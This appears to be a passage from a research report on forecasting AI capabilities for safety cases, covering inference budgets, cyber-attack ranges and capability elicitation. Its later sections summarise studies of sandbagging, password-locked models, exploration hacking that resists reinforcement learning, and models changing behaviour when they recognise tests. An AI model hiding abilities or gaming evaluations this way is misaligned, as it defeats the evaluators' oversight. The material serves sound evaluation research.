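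These rules raise scores in different ways. Counting any correct submission credits the model for answers it later abandoned, and that a user might not have recognised as correct. Feedback stops the model from settling on a wrong answer, so it keeps searching. The table shows how many points the models gained after their first submission, and what happened when the team divided the largest budget among ten separate attempts.

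| Benchmark | Later submissions, no feedback | Later submissions, with feedback | Ten short attempts instead of one long one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | +18.9 |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | +2.8 |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | +28.3 |

Feedback made a statistically clear difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models kept finding new correct answers for about a dozen submissions, which gave them many chances to use the feedback. With that many submissions, a lenient grader might eventually pass a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues checked this by having two stronger models re-mark a sample. The original grader had passed only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, so lenient marking can't explain the gain.

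The team also tried scoring only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, which is closer to how people use a model. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct solution kept it.

The gains from larger budgets in the first table leave out most of the effect of allowing multiple submissions, because the score at the usual budget already counts every answer submitted up to that point. Published tests commonly allow only one. Comparing a published one-submission score on SWE-Bench Pro with the best result under McFadyen and colleagues' rules could therefore show a difference of about 14 points, even though extra tokens beyond the usual budget account for only 0.3. A forecaster has to check both the budget and the submission rules behind each old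 score, or the margin will cover only one of them.

The right scoring rules for a safety case depend on how easily an attacker can check the model's answers. For hacking, where checks are quick and reliable, the higher scores are realistic. For laboratory work, the score for the last submission without feedback is a better guide.

### One long attempt or many short ones

Someone with a fixed inference budget can use it on one long attempt or divide it among several short ones. In a long attempt, the model can explore and can notice and correct mistakes, but a bad early decision may waste everything that follows. Separate attempts let the model start fresh, but their failures tend to be correlated, so each additional attempt adds less.

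McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt using the full budget with ten attempts each using a tenth of it, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where a model only has to write an answer. On the other three benchmarks, where the model works on files or runs code, splitting added 3 to 6 points, and only when the total budget was large (5 to 10 million tokens for TerminalBench and 23 to 30 million for SWE-Bench Pro). Splitting a smaller budget leaves each attempt with too few tokens to solve the task.

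Grading noise may have inflated the 28-point gain on HealthBench. The team found that its grader's scores there differed a lot from those of stronger graders, but about equally often in each direction, and concluded that the errors should cancel out. They would cancel in an average, but a model that gets credit if any of ten attempts scores above a cutoff benefits from errors in its favour and loses little from errors against it.

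On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the inference budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, the three newest of the six models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long attempt. Evaluators who test a new model with many short attempts because that worked best for older models may therefore miss what it can do in one long attempt.

An attacker will care more about the price of a success than the price of an attempt. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an attempt capped at $2 succeeds 1% of the time, one capped at $10 succeeds 20% of the time, and one capped at $50 succeeds 30% of the time. If every attempt uses its full budget, a success costs $200, $50 and about $167 respectively, so repeated $10 attempts are the cheapest choice. AISI and Irregular also found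 that on difficult tasks, the cost per success fell and then rose as the budget grew.

AISI suggests that evaluators look for the low point of this curve, to get a good estimate without overspending. That works for estimating what typical attackers will do. But that budget may be too low for a safety case, because some tasks are solved only in the $50 attempts, and an attacker who needs to break into one particular network may be willing to pay for them.

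### Is the curve still rising?

An evaluator who can't afford a larger budget can at least check whether the score had stopped improving. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling:

slope at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from one doubling of the token budget by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, gives the gain per tenfold increase. If a model scores 37% at half the token cap and 40% at the cap, the slope is 3/0.3, or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase. If the cap is 10 million tokens and the slope stays the same, the model would reach about 50% at 100 million. The calculation does not show how far beyond the cap the slope will hold.

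The team calls growth weak when the slope is below 1 point. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten on AISI's 71 short hacking tasks at 50 million. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, and on HealthBench every model had levelled off within the usual budget. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which extra tokens no longer let a model solve harder tasks.

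At a slope of 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, the last doubling adds only 0.3 points. Two successes during that doubling, out of 355 attempts (five at each of 71 hacking tasks), would exceed that gain. The result for any one model is therefore fragile, and the agreement among all ten is more convincing.

A flat curve can also mislead, because it can have several causes. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, the oldest and newest of five models both levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps and had little left to gain. The rules of the experiment can also flatten a curve. On SWE-Bench Pro, more than 90% of failed attempts ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and few ran out of tokens. A scaffold that pushed the model to try a different approach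 might have made the extra tokens useful. On TerminalBench, over a third of failed attempts did run out of tokens, which fits its rising curve.

### Cyber time horizons

AISI's hacking tasks allow a comparison in terms of time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI sets each task's length by timing human experts or, for most tasks, asking experts for an estimate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI limits these tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and that the results therefore understate what the models can do.

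AISI estimates that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increases the time horizon of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Another recent model's time horizon rises from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. A company with an 8-hour threshold would place the most capable models well below it at the smaller budget and well above it at the larger one, with no change to the weights.

Longer tasks benefit most from a larger budget because they need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. For 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's, AISI compared how long each task takes a person with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. Tokens grew as human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Individual tasks vary widely around this trend, and AISI has checked it only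 for hacking and software tasks.

Progress also appears faster at larger budgets. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon at the smaller budget was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing about sixfold a year. If that trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double every 2.9 months and grow about seventeenfold a year. This is only an illustration, because AISI fitted the 4.7-month figure to an earlier set of models. But a forecaster who measures the trend at a small budget and adds a fixed allowance for larger budgets will underestimate the horizon by more with each new model.

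The 14-hour figure is rough, and the evidence that a larger token budget lengthens the time horizon is much stronger than the evidence for how much. AISI's longest task in this set takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. In the earlier analysis, AISI wrote that without the token limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a horizon. Its later estimate uses a penalised statistical fit, which can give a finite answer even when a model solves almost everything. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so the set has no tasks hard enough to show the limit of its ability.

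Large inference budgets also cost little compared with paying a person to do the same work. In AISI's tests with Irregular, the average attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, and none cost as much as $60. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that costs can rise because models are taking on longer tasks or because they cost more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Only the second would make AI less attractive than hiring someone. A security expert who charges $100 an hour would charge $1,400 for a 14-hour job. AISI's prices come from somewhat older models than the 14-hour estimate, but even the most expensive attempt would have to cost more than twenty times as much before the expert became cheaper. A safety case therefore can't rely on attackers stopping at the budgets evaluators usually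 use.

### Attacks on a whole network

Short hacking tasks test one skill at a time, while a cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to combine many skills. In The Last Ones, a range that Folkerts and colleagues describe in a 2026 paper, the agent has to steal data from a protected database. The attack is a chain of 32 steps that includes finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimates that it would take an expert about 20 hours.

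No model that AISI tested finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI reports that with up to 100 million tokens, GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. That version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI expects results to improve further with budgets beyond 100 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they analysed on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million.

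An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have recorded no complete attacks, and might have concluded that no model could complete one. The number of steps completed gives earlier warning, because it rises with the budget before the first full success. However, the ranges have no active defenders, and the agent starts with network access. Larger budgets may help less against a real target, where a long attack gives defenders more time to notice it.

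Some of the improvement came from further training. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested had not completed Cooling Tower, and AISI notes that a later version of the same model can noticeably change AISI's estimates. A developer that tests an early version at a large budget still has to allow for later improvements to the model before release.

### Improvement beyond the training budget

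Before about November 2025, larger budgets rarely changed AISI's results. Models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and soon stopped making progress. New models then began to make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens.

Tillman's explanation is what he calls compute extrapolation, a model's ability to keep improving when it is given more computation per task than it used during reinforcement learning. He argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could make use of extra computation only up to about the amount they trained with. If training had allowed at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning, a budget of a million tokens would not have helped. Tillman believes that developers began to master compute extrapolation only within the past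 year, and perhaps only for some kinds of task.

A single unusually long training task should not change the comparison much, so Tillman sets the training level, N, at the point where 99% of all training computation went to tasks that used N or less. He then describes extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares the actual improvement beyond N with the improvement that the earlier part of the curve would predict:

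score at budget C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

Here f is the curve fitted to results at budgets below N and extended past N. Suppose N is 100,000 tokens, the model scores 40% there, and its score had risen 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. Extending the curve to 10 million tokens gives 60%. If the model actually scores 52%, it has gained 12 of the expected 20 points, so p is 0.6. If its score stops rising at 10 million tokens, the ceiling is 100. A forecast without compute extrapolation would have stayed at 40%.

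Margins based on older models can therefore be too small. A forecaster who gave an older model 100 times its training budget and saw almost no improvement might reasonably add only a small margin for larger budgets. For the model in the example, that margin would be about 12 points too small. Data from more models of the older kind would not help, because they would all show the same flat curve.

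Tillman's account fits both the timing of AISI's results and McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer models get more out of a single long attempt. On the short hacking tasks, newer models' scores rose more steeply with extra tokens. The rank correlation between release date and slope was 0.94, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. But none of these tests can confirm the explanation, because outsiders don't know how much computation each model used per task in training. Better models could also have steeper curves simply because they make fewer mistakes per step. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mostly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, while their token savings were less consistent.

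Developers know their own training budgets, so they could measure the ceiling and slope of their latest model and use them to forecast the next. But those measurements might become outdated. Tillman expects the ceiling and slope to improve as developers get better at managing a model's context and coordinating many agents. Some of those improvements can come from the scaffold. AISI's models could use 50 million tokens only because a tool kept compressing their history to fit the context window, and a better tool might raise the ceiling of a model that is already in use.

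### Cheaper tokens

McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at very large inference budgets indicate what well-funded attackers could do. Everyone else is limited to the capabilities seen at small budgets, but can afford larger budgets as token prices fall.

Suppose an attacker can spend $10 on each attempt, which buys 50 million tokens, and the model's success rate rises 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. If the token price falls to a tenth, the same $10 buys 500 million tokens and the success rate rises by about 10 points, without any new technique.

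The relevant price is the cost of running the model being assessed. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly, but part of that fall comes from newer models that do the same work with less computation. Someone who holds stolen weights benefits from cheaper chips and more efficient inference software, but not from a newer model's design. A forecaster who applies the general fall in prices to one set of weights will probably overestimate how much more inference the same money will buy.

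A developer can measure much of this gain in advance by testing at budgets that attackers can't yet afford. With a limit of 50 million tokens and an average cost of $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of AISI's 71 tasks cost about $3,550. A limit of 500 million might cost ten times that, or $35,500, which is very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. If the model stays below the threshold at 500 million tokens, a tenfold fall in price alone won't let an attacker who now pays for 50 million get it above the threshold. The margin would then need to cover only larger budgets and better ways of using them.

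Longer tasks make such tests more expensive. AISI cites Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, on which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding a program, a task that would take a human engineer weeks. AISI is working on methods to estimate results at very large budgets from cheaper runs, but it still lists as an open question whether this can be done.

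## How can an evaluator tell what a test has missed?

A forecast for a planned model starts from test results on earlier models, so it leaves out whatever their evaluators missed. A success is strong evidence that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that the model failed with the prompts, tools, training methods and token budget the evaluators used.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. Asking it to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not, because the prompt then supplies the ability. An evaluator cannot prove that a model lacks a capability, because nobody can rule out every reasonable prompt. Even doing so would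 not cover abilities that appear only after fine-tuning. But an evaluator can look for signs that another team would elicit better performance, starting with the failed runs.

### Why did the model fail?

METR's guidelines divide the tasks into a development set, which evaluators use to improve the agent, and a test set, which they save for the final measurement. Evaluators first give the model basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, along with the best scaffold they have. They then run the development tasks, study the failures, fix what they can and repeat. They can stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing.

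How they treat a failure depends on its cause:

| Kind of failure | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent waits for approval, though nobody is there to give it | Fix every one | Fix it and rerun, patch the run and continue, or count it as a success |
| Real limit | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Make a serious attempt to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
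| Trade-off | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix at least the five most important types, or treat them as spurious | Leave what remains as a failure, unless treating it as spurious |

An attacker would quickly fix a spurious failure, so leaving it in the score would make the model look safer than it is. Correcting a real limit during the test would amount to doing the task for the model. Trade-offs are harder to classify because a fix for one task can worsen performance on another. For instance, an agent that has learned to hurry may miss errors on other tasks.

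METR suggests that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct a spurious failure, and that such failures usually go wrong in the same direction. Always assuming a task is easier than it is would be this kind of bad habit, whereas a model has a real weakness if its estimates of how many tokens a plan will need are sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

How evaluators sort a model's failures can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model solves 10 of 40 test tasks, and the evaluators attribute its 30 failures to 6 spurious problems, 4 trade-offs and 20 real limits. The score is 25% as measured, 40% if spurious failures count as successes, and 50% if trade-offs do too. The higher figures are more cautious for a safety case but may be too high, because a run that got past one mistake might have failed later because of another. METR asks evaluators to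 write down why each run failed so that a third party can check their sorting against the transcripts.

Some patterns in the scores also suggest that a test has missed something. Failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and a much higher score on development tasks than on test tasks suggests that the evaluators have tuned the agent too closely to the development tasks. METR also expects a new model to be no worse than earlier ones at basic agent skills, so a decline in those skills is another warning sign. Lower scores on a few individual tasks are weak evidence of a problem, however, because AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks.

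At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and that another team probably couldn't improve much on their test score. They also declare that any safety margin they have calculated is sufficient. For the first declaration, they only have to know of no approach that would predictably work. METR accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week.

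METR proposes checking the declaration later by having another team try to beat the score, and by comparing the projected performance with what agents achieve. CORE-Bench had an accidental check of this kind when Carlini nearly doubled the benchmark team's score for Opus 4.5 by switching to Claude Code. A published record of such checks would help forecasters estimate how much careful evaluators usually miss, which they mostly can't do now. METR describes these guidelines as reasoned guesses, and it had not run a full evaluation under them when it wrote them.

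### How large a budget is enough?

METR counts failures caused by a wrongly set token limit as spurious, but evaluators often don't know what the right limit is. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget, which would give them a limit based on a model's "reach" (the hardest tasks it can solve) instead of its average score.

A model's reach, meaning the hardest task it can solve, can level off while its average success rate is still rising. Suppose the hardest task a model can solve takes a person 4 hours, whether the model has 10, 20 or 40 million tokens. Its success rate may keep rising with more tokens because it solves the same tasks more reliably, but 10 million were enough to measure its reach. If the model instead solves a 12-hour task with 40 million tokens, a test limited to 10 million would have underestimated its reach.

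McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if a model solves it in at least two independent attempts, which excludes lucky successes but also some genuine ones. With five attempts, a task that the model solves one time in ten would count as within reach only about 8% of the time. An attacker who can check the results would need about ten attempts on average to solve it, so the definition may be too strict for a safety case.

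Besides the rule against repeated answers, which may have flattened the SWE-Bench Pro curve, McFadyen and colleagues list limits on turns or time and poor handling of long contexts as ways a test can produce a plateau. It can be hard to tell whether this has happened. In a testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), nearly all successes came within 2.5 million tokens, and the evaluators concluded that allowing 5 million offered almost no benefit. But on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, one model reached the token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts and another in 19%. Most of the second model's failures ended for some other reason, so the token limit was probably not the main problem. The first model may have been repeating itself without making progress, or it may have needed far more than 5 million tokens.

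Looking at tasks one by one can help an evaluator judge whether a failed attempt needed a larger token budget. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) finds that a benchmark's smooth overall curve is better understood through its individual tasks, each of which a model tends to solve within a fairly narrow range of token counts on a logarithmic scale. If successes on a task cluster around 2 million tokens, an attempt that has failed after 40 million probably failed for some reason other than budget. An evaluator can't make this comparison for tasks the model has never solved, and those tasks matter most for a capability threshold.

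A token budget that was informative for last year's model may also be too small for the next one. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the largest useful budget grows over time, but finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. McFadyen and colleagues, however, found steeper gains in newer models on hacking tasks. Either result means that evaluators need to search for the plateau again with each model.

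### Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities

An evaluator of an ordinary model never learns how much the test missed. Researchers can address this by hiding an ability in a model and seeing which methods recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models to perform well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, aiming to match the score the model achieved with it.

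On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics usually unlocked the others, even when each area had its own password. However, training on a subject that the researchers had not locked did little to unlock the locked subjects.

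The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When they came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than the weaker model but often far below its own hidden level, however many demonstrations it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

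Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to check answers, recovered most of the hidden ability in writing and criticising code. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating such a poor mathematician that it produced too few correct answers for the reward to reinforce. The locks may also have been unusually easy to remove, because the researchers had added most of them to finished models. Unlocking took two to four times as much data in tiny models that had the lock from the start of training.

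Unlike Greenblatt and colleagues, who knew which models they had locked, the evaluators in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) were not told which models were hiding an ability. One team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability on at least one test, and another team had to identify those two. The evaluators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three honest ones as hiding an ability. One of the honest models was a small model padded to look larger, and its ordinary weakness looked suspicious because the evaluators expected more from a model of that apparent size.

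The evaluators then had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of one of the two sandbagging models. The evaluators ran out of time to try this on the only test where the other was sandbagging, so they still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues later confirmed that fine-tuning would have worked there too.

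The method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. One honest model gained 10 percentage points on a science test from the same treatment. The second sandbagging model gained about 35 points on hacking challenges, although the password raised its score by only 13. The gain is therefore a poor measure of what a model was concealing. A safety case doesn't need to separate concealed ability from other gains, because it relies on the highest score the evaluators can reach, and both count towards that.

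Less demanding methods did much worse. Prompts, even ones unrelated to the task, raised the scores of honest and sandbagging models by similar amounts. Training on one task and testing on another helped with the model that underperformed broadly, but not with the one that underperformed on a single test. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests did not help. Hofstätter and colleagues, among others, had succeeded with that method, but Taylor and colleagues point out that earlier work often used training examples much closer to the tests.

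Experiments suggest that the best elicitation method depends on how a model's ability is hidden. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared methods on base and instruction-tuned versions of a Mistral model. Some models had a password lock, and others had undergone circuit-breaking, which redirects a model's internal activity when it is given the hidden task. The table gives percent accuracy after each method.

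| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruction-tuned | Circuit-breaking, base | Circuit-breaking, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
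| New method, which adjusts groups of attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Worked examples did best on the password-locked base model but recovered less than half as much as the best method when the same model had undergone circuit-breaking. Fine-tuning had been effective in the earlier experiments but recovered little from the password-locked models. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points in one case, so a single run could have been badly misleading. Evaluators should therefore try several methods, repeat each one and use the best result.

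Two methods from August 2026 transplant internal activity from one run of a model into another. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) uses activity from runs in which the model performed honestly, and reports circuit-breaking as the method's limit. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) recovered the full hidden ability of three models by transplanting the internal traces of a password. Even a wrong password worked if it had the right format. Both methods depend on knowledge that an evaluator of an ordinary model may not have. The first needs about 40 pairs of honest and underperforming runs, and the second needs to know roughly what the password looks like.

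Reinforcement learning has a further weakness, called exploration hacking. A model must try good actions to be rewarded for them, so it can influence what it learns by avoiding them. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform in this way. The models resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on related ones. Current frontier models, without such training, also reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. Exploration hacking is a particular problem for evaluators because they turn to reinforcement learning when nobody can write good demonstrations.

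### What happens when a model knows it is being tested?

A model that sandbags without special training would first have to recognise a test, and newer models do this well. The think tank IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Evaluators who rely on a model to mention that it suspects a test will therefore miss most cases.

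When a model recognises that it is being tested, the result sometimes changes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, examines Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated behaviour audit, a judge model found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5, an earlier model. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

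*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) summarises some causal evidence from OpenAI and Apollo Research. The researchers saw more covert behaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, and less when they introduced such reasoning. This experiment and Anthropic's audit show that awareness of being tested can distort a measurement, but a forecaster can't use them to correct a capability score because they concern how models behave rather than what they can do.

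The distortion could also make a model look more capable than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may use its knowledge of a test to cheat or to underperform. For example, it might recognise a benchmark and look up the answers. Adding a margin would then raise an estimate that was already too high.

Sandbagging is the more dangerous error, and it can throw off a forecast by more than it lowers a model's score. Suppose three successive models have true time horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours, but the third sandbags and scores only 5. The measured horizon has grown by a factor of about 1.6 per model, so the forecast for the fourth is 7.9 hours, just below an 8-hour threshold, while the true trend gives 16 hours. If sandbagging had lowered all three scores by the same proportion, the growth rate would have been right and only the level too low.

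Test results alone rarely show what a test has missed. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method from psychologists who assess whether patients are faking memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. A score of 10 would be so unlikely by chance that the person probably knew the answers and avoided them. However, when researchers told small language models to underperform, the models tended to favour a particular answer position instead of avoiding the right answer, so this method did not expose them.

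A developer also can't count on sandbagging to keep a stolen model harmless, because if one good demonstration is enough to restore a hidden ability, a thief can restore it too.

### When does a test result set an upper limit?

According to Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, before treating an elicited score as a ceiling, a developer must show that its evaluators can bring out a dangerous capability at least as well as whatever might do so later. That could be a person who improves the model, or the model itself, if it performs better in use than it did in the test.

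Consider a model that may be holding back. A developer could train it to follow every request, including harmful ones, and then prompt it to do its best. Such training should remove widespread habits like refusal, because they show up in many of the training examples. It may not remove sandbagging that the model reserves for a few important tasks. For those, Redwood Research suggests fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself, and the developer then has to defend several claims:

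- A model that underperforms on the test tasks would also do so on the training tasks. With only ten dangerous tasks, split evenly between training and testing, the one task on which it sandbags may be in the test half. Taylor and colleagues' second sandbagging model, which hid its ability on a single test, shows how this can go wrong.
- Underperforming makes the model score worse in training. This fails if the people writing demonstrations or grading answers are less capable than the model, much as weak demonstrations failed in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments. Imitating people can also be the wrong strategy for a model. On one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did.
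- Training removes the behaviour that it penalises. Jang and colleagues' models are a counterexample for reinforcement learning.

Redwood Research argues that fine-tuning should usually remove sandbagging quickly, because "don't hold back" is simple to learn. Experiments with several different kinds of hidden ability would support that argument, but the circuit-breaking results suggest that the mechanism matters more than the argument implies. In all these experiments, people built the models to underperform, and a model that came to do so by itself might respond differently. Researchers can also only check that a method recovers abilities they already know about.

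Redwood Research also thought models at the time were not capable enough for targeted sandbagging, which would let a developer skip this part of the argument. That view is harder to defend now that frontier models can reason about suppressing their own exploration.

Bounding what people might do is simpler, because the evaluator only has to compare their labour and skill with the testers'. If the main worry is lone terrorists using a hosted model, a team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber them and be more skilled. When researchers publish a better scaffold, the contractors can use it too, so they should stay ahead if they keep repeating the tests.

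The comparison fails if the weights are public, because the whole machine-learning research community may then try to improve the model. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a team to stand in for that community. OpenAI's researchers could simulate one well-funded attacker on gpt-oss, but not everyone who would work on it in later years. Redwood Research instead proposes forecasting improvements and retesting as methods advance. Retesting protects people only while the developer can still restrict the model, so a safety case for open weights, or one that accounts for possible theft, has to rely on the forecast.

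## How can elicited capability be forecast before training?

Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how much computing power the run will use, what data it will include and when the model should be ready, and has test results from earlier models. Forecasters have four main methods for using this information to predict what the new model will do once someone elicits it well. Each method includes some elicitation gains and leaves out others, so adding a standard allowance on top may count the same gain twice.

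### Extending the trend of past models

The simplest method needs only release dates and the best score anyone got from each leading model around its release. The forecaster fits a line through the scores and extends it to the planned model's release date. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters usually describe the trend by its doubling time.

The choice of starting year can change the forecast a great deal. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that horizons doubled about every 196 days from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. It estimates the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, at 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours. The forecast for a model released 400 days later, at the end of 2026, is then

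5.3 hours × 2^(400/d)

where d is the doubling time in days. This comes to about 22 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 44 hours with 131 and 120 hours with 89.

Recent models are a better guide to current training methods, but a short period of fast progress can mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's tasks with results from 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore move a model's time horizon from one end of that range to the other. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, a tenfold increase, takes a much larger improvement. METR puts GPT-4o's horizon at about 6 minutes, so the trend since 2024 probably includes most of the 2-to-30-minute range, and its 89-day doubling time may be too short for longer tasks.

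This method's main weakness is that it assumes the pace of improvement will stay the same. The best models' rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. According to the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's models caused that change, and Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. A forecast based only on Anthropic's earlier models would have missed this speedup, although OpenAI's record already showed that it was possible.

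### Adding a gain to a plain forecast

A developer planning an unusually large run, or a new training technique, can start from compute instead of the calendar. The forecaster fits a curve to the scores that earlier models got without enhancements, then multiplies the planned compute by the compute-equivalent gain, g, of the techniques people are likely to use. Most benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, which becomes a straight line when written as log-odds:

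ln(S/(1 − S)) = a + b × log₁₀(g × C)

Here S is the score as a fraction, C is the planned training compute, and a and b come from the fit. Suppose the planned model would score 30% without enhancements and b is 1. A gain of 5 raises the forecast to 46%, and a gain of 30 raises it to 65%. Davidson and colleagues gave 5 to 30 as the typical range for a single technique, so even a perfect forecast of the score without enhancements leaves an uncertainty of about 19 percentage points.

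The weak point is therefore g, which varies between tasks and model sizes and is undefined for tasks that a plain model can't do. But this method is the only one of the four that can easily include a technique too new to have affected past scores. In early 2024, a developer that had tried reasoning training on a small model could have added its effect to a forecast, even though the trend of past models included no reasoning models.

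### Fine-tuning smaller models

If every existing model scores no better than chance on a task, there is no trend to extend. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gets some information from such models by fine-tuning them on the task, which can give them an ability that models without fine-tuning would show only at a larger scale. The more examples the researchers used, the weaker the model could be and still beat chance.

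The method has four steps:

1. Collect models of different strengths. Copies saved at different points in a single training run are enough.
2. Fine-tune them on different amounts of data for the task and measure their scores.
3. For each amount of data, estimate how low a model's pre-training loss must be before its score rises above chance.
4. Extrapolate that loss to a handful of examples, which is about as many as a user would put in a prompt.

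Snell and colleagues fit the results with two formulas:

score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + c

L is the model's pre-training loss, which is lower for stronger models, and B is roughly the score from guessing. D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) is the loss at which scores start to rise. The remaining constants come from the fit.

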